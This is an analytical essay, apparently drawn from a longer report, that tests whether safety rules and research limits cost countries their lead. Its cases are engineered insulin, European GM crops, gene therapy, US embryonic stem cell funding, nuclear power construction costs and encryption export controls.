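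The delay satisfies the first two conditions, and for more than a decade it satisfied the third. It probably also changed who profited from the first generation of engineered insulin. But the damage to Frankfurt was not permanent. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, Hoechst's pharmaceutical subsidiary and Pfizer planned one of the world's largest insulin plants there in 1998 and had it built in 28 months. Another Frankfurt plant, finished in early 2003, made insulin glargine, which became the world's best-selling insulin under the name Lantus. The plant supplied Germany, Britain and the United States, and Pharmaceutical Technology puts its output at about 1,700 kilograms a year.

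It is also hard to say how much German research the dispute drove abroad. In 1981, three years before it announced the insulin plant, Hoechst agreed to fund molecular biology at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston because of the scientists there.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

The European Union (EU) gave its last approval for planting a genetically modified crop in October 1998. The next year several member governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. Field trials stayed legal, but companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell.

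Companies and institutes notified European authorities of 1,687 field trials between 1991 and 2001. The annual number fell by 76 percent from 1998 to 2001, and Mitchell's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003) put the fall since 1998 at 87 percent. Over the same period, the worldwide area planted with modified crops grew (CORDIS, *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*).

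Laboratory research suffered as well. In a survey for the European Commission, 39 percent of all respondents and 61 percent of those in the private sector had canceled research projects on genetically modified organisms in the previous four years (Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*). A manager at the seed company Advanta explained why in *RIP GM crops*, an article on the website of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against such crops. Breeders design a plant in the laboratory, test it in a field, and return to the laboratory to correct its faults. They can't do this without field trials, and Advanta expected to dismantle its genetic engineering laboratories.

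It is unclear how much of this the halt itself caused, because European shoppers had turned against modified food at about the same time and supermarkets were taking it off their shelves. A comparison between Europe and the United States therefore mixes the effect of the rules with that of a collapse in demand, which can bias a difference-in-differences estimate. About 22 percent of the survey's respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for canceling projects, according to Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (2003). If that figure and the 39 percent are both shares of all respondents, the law was the main reason in a little over half of the cases. The two causes are also not fully separate, since governments imposed the halt largely because voters disliked the crops.

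New rules did not bring the research back. Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reported that the number of trials kept falling steeply in most member countries after a revised EU directive took effect in 2001. In 2004 the EU began approving modified crops again, mostly for import. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing modified crops for the European market. A 2015 law let each member country ban cultivation, and many did. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing rules also covered crops made with newer gene-editing methods. Negotiators for the EU's parliament and governments did not agree to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of those rules until December 2025.

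This case comes closest of any in biotechnology to meeting all four conditions. The rules slowed European research but not American research, and the resulting gap has lasted more than twenty years. American companies and farmers gained from it, though the gain was commercial and had little to do with security. In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, the leading American developer of modified crops. The purchase returned a share of the profits to Europe, but much of the research stayed in the United States.

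### Gene therapy after 1999

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, usually using a modified virus to carry them. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with such a virus. The FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000 and watched others more closely, but never halted the whole field. It suspended another group of trials in 2003, after two children in a French study developed leukemia.

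In October 2003 China became the first country to approve a gene therapy for sale. Gendicine uses a virus to carry a tumor-suppressing gene into head and neck cancers. Chinese regulators approved it mainly on evidence that it shrank tumors, without proof that patients lived longer. The American company Introgen had developed a very similar treatment, but the FDA never approved it. China approved a second gene therapy in 2005. Europe approved its first in 2012, and the United States approved its first in 2017.

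Judged by the first two conditions alone, American caution had lost the country its lead. But Gendicine never won approval in the United States or Europe, and the treatments that later changed medicine came from elsewhere. In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack leukemia, and Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness. Zolgensma, for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants, followed in 2019. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, where Gelsinger had died, did much of the early work on Kymriah and Luxturna and discovered the virus that carries the gene in Zolgensma.

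The United States recovered because it had public research money, trained scientists and investors willing to wait, much the same factors that OTA had ranked highest in 1984. High American drug prices also made rare diseases profitable to treat. The setback may have improved the science. James Wilson, who led the institute that ran Gelsinger's trial, turned to a different family of viruses that provoke weaker immune reactions, and that work produced the virus used to deliver Zolgensma's gene. But other laboratories were studying this family of viruses before 1999, so treatments using them might have reached patients anyway.

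China has since become a serious competitor. By the early 2020s it was running more trials of treatments that work like Kymriah than the United States was. But it relied on methods that American researchers had largely developed, and its head start with Gendicine contributed little.

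## Did US limits on embryonic stem cell funding hand the field to other countries?

The US limits on embryonic stem cell funding are easier to study than Europe's halt on genetically modified crops because they began on a known date, applied in one country and did not cover related fields of biology.

An embryonic stem cell can develop into almost any kind of cell in the body. Researchers hoped to use them to replace the brain cells that die in Parkinson's disease, for example. Scientists obtain the cells by destroying a human embryo about a week old. The cells can then divide indefinitely, and biologists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a line. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin reported the first human lines in 1998. The company Geron supported his work because Congress had banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos.

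### What the policy allowed

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush agreed to fund research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put their number at more than 60. The lines had to come from embryos left over from fertility treatment, donated with consent and without payment. The government would not fund work on lines from embryos destroyed after that date, or the creation or cloning of embryos for research. Bush defended the limit on moral grounds, saying that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made", but that funding work on new ones would encourage people to destroy more embryos.

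Companies, donors and states could still fund any research that state law allowed. But the federal government funded most academic research, and scientists with federal grants had to run a separate laboratory if they also wanted to use newer lines. Only 21 of the approved lines ever became available, and most had been grown on mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients.

Bush was the first president to fund research on human embryonic stem cells. President Clinton's administration had invited applications on looser terms but left office before making any grants. Bush's policy therefore offered more than scientists had in 2000, but on stricter terms than they had expected. Whether it counts as a constraint depends on which of these it is compared with.

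President Obama revoked it on March 9, 2009, with *Executive Order 13505*. Scientists could then use federal money to study newer lines, but still not to create or destroy embryos.

### The first counts

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that reported work with human embryonic stem cells. Of the papers from 2002 to 2004 that they could rank by journal, 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from international teams. They called the gap "surmountable" but feared it would grow. American institutions were still entering the field, making up 32 of the 74 that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004.

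One country will often publish less than the rest of the world combined, so this count needs a benchmark. *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (Levine, 2008) compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching off chosen genes that also dates from 1998, and with a sample of leading work in molecular biology. By 2006, American scientists had written 36 percent of the papers that cited Thomson's discovery, compared with 47 percent for RNA interference and 46 percent for the broader sample. Israel's share of the stem cell papers was 6.5 times its share of the broader sample, and Singapore's was 8.8 times its own. Both countries had permissive policies and funded the research. But Israeli scientists had worked with Thomson on the first stem cell lines, so Israel would probably have been strong in the field regardless of US policy.

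Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010), in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, disagreed that the United States was falling behind. They objected that counting papers that cite Thomson includes some that only discuss stem cells and misses many later experiments. They looked instead for papers that reported experiments and found 989 by the end of 2008. American groups had written 41 percent of them, including 15 of the 20 that were cited most in 2008. The American share had stayed near 40 percent since 2003. This count measures the research better than Levine's, but it has no comparison field, so it can't show whether the American share would have been higher without the policy.

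### An estimate from citations

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) makes the most careful estimate, using a form of difference-in-differences. It compares 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a government review finished two months before Bush's decision, with 51 important papers on RNA interference. American scientists had pioneered both fields, and few laboratories could easily switch between them. Scientists who build on a discovery normally cite it, so the study counts the American and foreign papers that cited this work in each year from 1996 to 2007.

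The estimate measures how far American follow-up work on stem cells lagged behind foreign work, beyond any similar lag in RNA interference. American stem cell research could therefore grow and still show a shortfall.

The shortfall was 35 to 40 percent on average, and most of it came early. Furman and colleagues also tried two other comparisons, papers from the same issues of the same journals and research on adult or animal stem cells:

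| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% | −36% | +5% |

With RNA interference as the comparison, the shortfall had narrowed to about 21 percent by 2007, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The August 2001 decision could hardly have halved that year's output, because a biology paper takes at least six months to go from experiment to print. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty. Nobody knew after the 2000 election what the new president would allow, and his administration had frozen the grant applications already submitted. The estimate for 1999 is also already 36 percent below the benchmark, which weakly suggests that the two fields were not on parallel trends before the policy. With so few papers that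 early, the gap could be noise.

The last row of the table is the most important evidence on whether the damage lasted. Furman and colleagues distrust it because a scientist who gave up on embryonic cells could easily move to adult or animal ones. But such moves would raise American output in the comparison field, making the loss look bigger, not smaller. The policy may also have hurt American work on other stem cells, since many laboratories used several kinds. Alternatively, American stem cell research may have been losing ground for unrelated reasons, in which case the smaller estimates are closer to the truth.

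Output from the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost to its expected level, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, which few universities could have done. Americans published fewer papers with foreign colleagues in 2001, but there was no shortfall after that.

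### A later study that found no overall loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that the funding limits had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published through 2010. The United States contributed to 34 percent of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than its 29 percent share of other stem cell research over the same years.

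The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Their results differ for reasons other than how they assign papers to countries. Vakili and colleagues credit every country with an author on a paper, while Furman and colleagues credit only the corresponding author's country. But when Furman and colleagues counted every paper with an American author, they still found shortfalls of 52 percent for 2002–2003 and 27 percent for 2004–2007.

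The period studied matters more. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the early years barely affect their total. If Americans wrote 20 percent of a field's first 100 papers and 35 percent of the next 1,700, their overall share would still be 34 percent. Vakili and colleagues report an early lag, which they say lasted until state money arrived in 2005. Furman and colleagues also found no shortfall after 2003 when they used other stem cell research as their benchmark, as Vakili and colleagues did.

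Both studies therefore support a loss in the first few years and a recovery by the end of the decade, but they disagree about 2004 to 2006. For those years, the main estimate by Furman and colleagues puts American output roughly 25 to 35 percent below the expected level.

Vakili and colleagues found that countries with flexible policies had 54 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 43 percent of other stem cell research. Countries with tighter restrictions, such as Germany, Japan, France and Italy, had 11 percent compared with 28. The flexible countries' extra share came from these countries, not from the United States. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Levine found that Japan and France were also weak in RNA interference. But it suggests that legal restrictions on research reduce a country's share of the field much more than a limit on one source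 of funding does.

American hesitation may also have encouraged rivals. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working in the field called it a strategic opportunity because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue it. Such encouragement would make *r*, the rival's delay, negative. But the effect in China can't have been large. Despite its permissive policy, China produced only 6 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 11 percent of those on other stem cells.

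### The search for new lines

The clearest American loss was in creating new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, divided the research into creating lines, turning the cells into other cell types, and using them in medicine. The American share of work on creating lines fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then rose to 27 percent in 2006–2008. The American share of the other two kinds of research rose after 2001.

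That pattern fits the policy well. Congress had already barred federal money for making lines, but after 2001 there was also less reason to make them with private money, because colleagues with federal grants couldn't use them. But the 14 percent rests on only five American papers, four of them written with foreign partners. Over the whole period, 70 percent of American papers on making lines had foreign co-authors, compared with 37 percent of those on turning the cells into other types.

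A shortage of new stem cell lines did less harm than it might have, because scientists who were allowed to use newer lines often used the old ones. Löser and colleagues found that about three-quarters of British papers and 90 percent of Canadian papers used Thomson's older Wisconsin lines, although both countries allowed research on newer ones.

### Companies

A loss in published research might matter little if companies kept developing treatments. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, tracked treatments made from living cells as they entered testing. American companies started 26 such projects in 2002 and 10 in 2005, while the number started by foreign companies rose from 5 to 24. American companies led again in 2006.

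American projects begun between 2001 and 2003 also failed more often than foreign ones, 92 percent against 85 percent. Huang and Jong consider the difference significant after adjusting for the companies and projects involved, but only 52 of the projects were American. Of those, 48 failed, and about 44 would have failed at the foreign rate. American projects begun from 2004 to 2008 failed less often than foreign ones.

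It is also doubtful how much of this the policy caused. The data cover all cell therapies, and more than a third of the American projects used patients' own cells, which the policy didn't restrict. Huang and Jong suggest that the limits discouraged investors across the field. That is possible, but biotechnology share prices had also collapsed after 2000, which would have made it harder for young American companies to raise money even without the limits.

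### Why the setback was short

Private money arrived before state money. Furman and colleagues found that the recovery had begun by 2004, before states had paid out much. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research that year, but lawsuits held up the program, and in December 2005 New Jersey became the first state to fund research projects. State money probably helped sustain the recovery. According to Vakili and colleagues, the number of papers rose quickly from about 2007 in states that had funded the work early and fell in states that never funded it.

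The reprogrammed cells came too late to start the recovery. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory at Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones in 2006. It did the same with human cells in 2007, at the same time as Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin. The method destroys no embryos, so American scientists could use federal money for it. At first it added to embryonic research instead of replacing it. Löser and colleagues found 66 papers on reprogrammed human cells from the first nine months of 2009, 47 of which also used embryonic cells or material derived from them. Scientists published 342 papers on embryonic cells over the same months.

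In the long run, reprogramming made a lead in embryonic lines less valuable. Doctors could in principle make stem cells from a patient's own tissue and avoid immune rejection, though *Derivation of Two New Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines* notes that reprogrammed cells may keep traces of the tissue they came from. Reprogramming also came from a country that had restricted embryonic research and fallen behind in it.

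The policy and the uncertainty before it probably meet the first two conditions, since they slowed American research for about three years while several rivals were free to continue. Most of the evidence suggests that the third condition is not met, as there is little sign that any other country gained a lasting advantage from the delay. The first patient to receive a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells was treated in the United States in October 2010, in a trial run by Geron with cells from one of Thomson's original lines. The national counts stop in 2010, however, so a small lasting loss is possible, especially at universities without rich donors.

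## Did safety regulation cost Western countries their lead in nuclear power?

The American nuclear industry has never recovered from the 1970s, whereas American stem cell research recovered from its funding limits within a few years. The United States developed reactors for submarines in the 1950s, then built the world's largest fleet of nuclear power plants, and it still generates more nuclear electricity than any other country. But its output has been flat since 2006. China's output grew by almost 800 percent over about the same period, from a very low base. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, puts it at 62 percent of the American total in 2025. China also has more reactors under construction than any other country, and Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, thinks it could pass the United States in capacity before 2030.

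### How American reactors became expensive

Construction accounts for most of the cost of nuclear electricity. Economists usually compare plants by their overnight cost, which is the cost of construction excluding interest. American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. By the late 1970s, similar reactors routinely took 150 to 200 months, and some plants finished after 1979 cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

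Safety rules multiplied over the same years. The Atomic Energy Commission had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had 143 in 1978. A 1971 federal court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required regulators to review each plant's effect on the environment. Pielke reports that the revised rules affected 88 reactors whose owners were already seeking permits, building or waiting for a license.

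*Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), published by IFP, an innovation policy think tank, describes how the new requirements changed plant design. Engineers strengthened buildings against earthquakes and moved backup equipment away from the main equipment so that one fire couldn't destroy both. An industry group estimated that during the 1970s such changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed for each unit of capacity, and tripled the design work.

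Many of the rules applied to half-built plants, so crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. Even small corrections became slow. When workers at an ordinary power plant find that two components collide, they move one. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers had to record the collision, refer it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times.

Regulators had good reasons for some of the later rules. Nuclear plant designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault, and they had also underestimated the risk of tornadoes. Without those rules, plants would have been cheaper but less able to survive earthquakes and tornadoes.

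### What the cost studies attribute to safety rules

The largest estimate, from a 1980 study that IFP cites, is that regulation added 176 percent to the cost of a plant between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, making it about 2.8 times as expensive. But plants started in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much as those started ten years earlier, so later rules and other factors must account for another threefold increase.

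*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed breakdown of rising construction costs. Across 107 American plants, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For one standard Westinghouse design, the paper divides the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of that increase, rather than the materials, equipment and labor that go directly into the plant.

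Pielke largely attributes the 72 percent to regulation, but Eash-Gates and colleagues don't divide it between safety rules and other causes. They quote a 1988 government review that blamed the spread of rules, constant redesign to comply with them, too little time between design and construction, and low morale, without saying how much each mattered.

They do estimate the effect of safety rules on one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and procedures that interrupted the work, about 40 percent to other inefficiencies on site, and about 30 percent to research and redesign. The redesign was also partly for safety. Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete so that air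 could flow between them and cool the reactor without an operator's help, but this required steel five times as thick.

The 30 percent figure applies only to the containment building, though people often quote it as if it applied to whole plants, as IFP does. The building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and the share for the rest of the plant could be higher or lower than 30 percent.

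Falling labor productivity is a major factor in every account of the rising cost of building nuclear plants. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity also fell in the rest of the construction industry, but only about a fifth as fast. In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear plants lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work. Changing rules cause rework and can disrupt deliveries and schedules, but a shortage of tools is mostly a failure of management.

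Overnight cost leaves out interest. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest was about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would have cost about $1.5 billion in the first case and $2.9 billion in the second. Safety rules added to interest costs by slowing construction, but they did not cause the high interest rates of the period.

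Another common explanation for rising costs is that American utilities built too few copies of each design, because they bought many different designs from four competing manufacturers. Yet costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Plants of the same design still differed from each other, and each new one met stricter rules than the last, so these cost increases don't show that identical plants would have been just as expensive.

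### France, Japan and South Korea

If safety regulation inevitably made reactors expensive, costs should have risen in every country that had it. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus tested this in 2016 with overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes their results. The institute favors nuclear power and employed two of the three researchers. They found that the American increase was exceptional and that costs in South Korea fell. Pielke gives these figures from their data, per kilowatt in 2010 dollars:

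| | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (finished in the 1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–$2,400 (started in the 1970s) | $2,200–$5,700 (started 1980–2004) |
| South Korea | about $3,500 (started in 1972) | $1,690 (started in 1997) |

South Korea began by importing large reactors that other countries had already developed, so it skipped the expensive experiments. In 1984 it settled on a standard design, which one state-owned company built repeatedly. The builders had to follow safety rules, but the rules and the design seldom changed during construction.

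France's costs at least doubled, even though it also had one state-owned utility and repeated its designs. Costs rose only a little within each series of similar plants, but more whenever the country moved to a more complex design. Plants within a series typically took 65 to 90 months to build. The Cato Institute describes milder versions of the American pattern in France, Canada and West Germany, where costs fell at first and then rose as each country built most of its fleet.

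*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects that overnight costs leave out the interest that accumulates during delays, that the French figures understate the increase in costs, and that nobody could verify the South Korean figures. The last objection is serious because the South Korean utility supplied its own numbers without an independent audit. South Korea may also have saved money by checking less. In 2012 it emerged that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts, and the resulting delays helped increase construction time from a little over 50 months to more than 70 for the next plants. Those plants also cost somewhat more, at $1,762 to $2,061 per kilowatt.

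Even if South Korea's costs only stayed level, the comparison is evidence against the idea that regulation alone made American reactors ten times as expensive. But American regulation may still share the blame, because its rules often changed during construction. Hoechst's insulin plant in Frankfurt faced the same kind of uncertainty. American builders could sometimes cope with the changes. The second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida, finished in 1983, took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, while other plants under the same regulators took twice as long.

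### The cancelled orders

American electricity use roughly doubled between 1963 and 1973, and utilities ordered plants expecting it to keep doubling every ten years. In the decade after the 1973 oil crisis, it grew by only about 25%, so utilities needed about a quarter of the new supply they had planned.

Reactor orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. The timing suggests that demand and money mattered more than safety rules in ending the orders. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came in 1971, and the next two years were among the industry's best. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which did not have to meet the NRC's requirements.

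But utilities finished many more coal plants than they cancelled, and demand can't explain why reactors fared worse. By the late 1970s a reactor was a much riskier purchase than a coal plant because nobody could predict its cost or completion date. By lengthening construction, rules also made utilities more vulnerable to changes in demand, since a company that needs ten years to build a plant instead of five has to forecast demand five years further ahead. Some utilities also deliberately slowed construction of reactors whose power they no longer needed, which lengthened building times and added interest.

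Growth in electricity demand slowed in France too, but the French government kept building reactors because it wanted to replace imported oil. By the late 1980s France had more nuclear capacity than it needed and was exporting electricity. Most American utilities were private companies that had to persuade lenders and state officials that a plant was worth its cost.

### Three accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and ordered changes throughout the industry. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* notes that about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time. According to Pielke, the median plant in that group cost 2.8 times as much as the median plant finished before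 the accident and took 2.2 times as long to build.

These ratios overstate the effect of the Three Mile Island accident, because costs were already rising. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, dates the change from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and 1970s. IFP cites an estimate that the safety changes after the accident added only 10 percent to the labor cost of a new plant and 15 percent to the cost of its materials. Making the same changes to a half-built plant was far more expensive, which probably explains some of the difference. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that construction slowed suddenly between 1979 and 1980.

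After the accident, no American utility began building another reactor for three decades. It is hard to tell how much regulation was to blame, because the accident led to many of the new rules and also frightened the public and lenders, who might have turned against nuclear power even if the NRC had changed nothing.

Accidents also slowed nuclear programs in other countries. After a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. The Soviet Union abandoned many of its planned reactors. France, Japan and South Korea kept building new ones.

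In 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan shut down all its reactors and has restarted fewer than half of them. Germany closed eight reactors that year and its last three in 2023. China stopped approving new plants until October 2012.

In the race models' terms, a reactor accident is a disaster that harms every competitor, but it does the most harm to the country where it happens. Japan had built plants faster than the United States or France for decades, and it lost more nuclear electricity to one accident than to any safety rule. A fair estimate of how much a rule sets back a program therefore has to subtract the losses from the accidents it prevents. Nobody can count those accidents directly, but if stricter requirements for cooling systems or sea walls had prevented Fukushima, they would have saved many times what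 they cost.

### China's expansion

China had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and has approved about ten more each year since 2022. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) compiles construction costs from public sources. American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, while Chinese costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. Chinese reactors typically take five to six years to build, about half as long as French or American ones.

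Liu and colleagues give Chinese manufacturers most of the credit for holding down costs, because they gradually replaced foreign suppliers and sell some parts at half the price of imports. Liu and colleagues also credit stable rules, cheap loans to state-owned companies and guaranteed electricity prices, but they don't estimate how much safety rules affected costs in any country. Plants with more Chinese parts cost less, but they were usually built later, by more experienced builders, so the correlation can't show how much the parts themselves saved.

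China got ahead with safety requirements in place, and after Fukushima it adopted more advanced safety features with help from French and American partners. Lower wages and interest rates would have made its reactors cheaper than Western ones even under identical rules.

The AP1000, an American reactor designed by Westinghouse, allows a closer comparison because China and the United States both built it. China's first, at Sanmen, took more than nine years to build and entered service in 2018. The first American one, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took a little over ten and entered service in 2023. Both countries were slow to build a design that was new to them, but China was building dozens of other reactors at the same time, while the United States had almost no one left who had built one.

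Safety rules slowed American construction, so the first of the four conditions holds, although no study shows that they caused most of the slowdown. The second also holds, because neither South Korea nor China changed its rules during construction as often as the United States did. The third holds more clearly here than in any of the biotechnology cases, except perhaps genetically modified crops in Europe.

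Russia and China now sell reactors abroad, often with loans and fuel contracts that tie the buyer to them for decades, while American companies sell very few. American utilities burned coal and gas instead of building more reactors, which polluted the air but supplied enough electricity. China began its program with imported reactors long after American orders had stopped, and it would probably have built a large fleet whatever the United States did. A healthier American industry would have given China more competition for export sales.

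### Faster licensing since 2025

The United States is now revising its nuclear regulations, which will test how much of the problem they cause. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to work faster. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set deadlines for licensing decisions and required the agency to rewrite its regulations. In a letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision and questioned whether the NRC had studied their combined effect on safety.

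One of the new rules covers public hearings, where opponents can challenge an application. These hearings often took years and began only after the NRC's staff had finished its review. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reported that hearings will now run alongside the staff's review and that most should end in about a year. The change speeds up decisions without lowering the standard a reactor must meet.

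Another proposal would change the standard. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the NRC wants to drop a fifty-year-old principle that operators must keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, even when it is already below the legal limit. The legal limits would stay the same. The NRC's chairman expects little change at existing plants but thinks clearer requirements would help companies designing new ones.

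Approvals have become quicker. In September 2026 the NRC allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to build a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November it issued its third construction permit that year for an advanced design, covering four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. Both projects still need operating licenses.

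The Department of Energy has a faster route for test reactors, which it authorizes itself (Department of Energy, 2026). Four of these reactors had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by July 4, 2026. The company Aalo did so eight months after breaking ground, in a zero-power test, which shows that the reaction works but generates no electricity.

None of this yet shows that the United States can build commercial reactors cheaply. August (2026) reported in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that Dow said its permit was not a final decision to build. Patteson (2026) reported in *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline* that the government is also planning $17.5 billion in loans for ten large reactors, so if construction picks up, it will be hard to say how much the new rules contributed.

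Most of the problems at Vogtle came after the NRC licensed the new reactors in 2012. A 2009 rule on aircraft strikes had forced Westinghouse to redesign the containment building, and some people blame part of the delay on that change. But the Department of Energy traced the overruns to incomplete engineering, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and components that failed inspection 40 to 80 percent of the time. The plant's second new reactor cost less to build than the first because the workers had learned from their mistakes.

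## Did export controls cost the countries that imposed them?

Export controls limit whom a country's companies may sell to, unlike nuclear safety rules, which limit what they may build. The country that imposes the controls gives up sales and some influence over the buyers, and its rival may lose the progress that the technology would have brought.

An export control can harm either the rival or the exporter without harming the other. Suppose a rival wants to buy 100 machines and the exporter's government forbids the sale. If a third country can supply 90 similar machines, the rival ends up only 10 short, but if nobody else makes them, it ends up 100 short. The exporter loses nothing if it can sell the machines elsewhere at the same price, even if the rival gets none. A control harms the exporter most when it has no other buyer and the rival has another supplier, which then earns the money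 and can use it to make better machines.

That third country is often the competitor that matters for the four conditions. American controls on satellites targeted China, for example, but European companies gained from them.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper would have to try. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition because it wanted its police and intelligence agencies to be able to read intercepted messages. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard of the time, used 56 bits, which allows about 65,000 times as many keys, and stronger methods used 112 bits or more.

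In the mid-1990s the Computer Systems Policy Project, an association of computer makers, warned that the United States would lose $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of the controls. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated the cost at $35 billion to $96 billion over the next five years.

Nobody could test the second forecast, because the government was already loosening the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the first steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and eased the limits on products with "key recovery", which lets someone other than the user obtain the key. In 1998 his administration relaxed the limits on 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries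 after a one-time review.

Foreign substitutes for American encryption products were easy to find. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than DES, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey counted products rather than sales, and the internet was growing so fast that many of these products would probably have appeared even without American controls.

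The German company Brokat is better evidence of lost business. It broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. American companies had lost sales of a much larger product because of a limit on one small feature. But a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that customers couldn't judge how strong a product's encryption was, so some chose foreign products whose makers merely claimed it was stronger.

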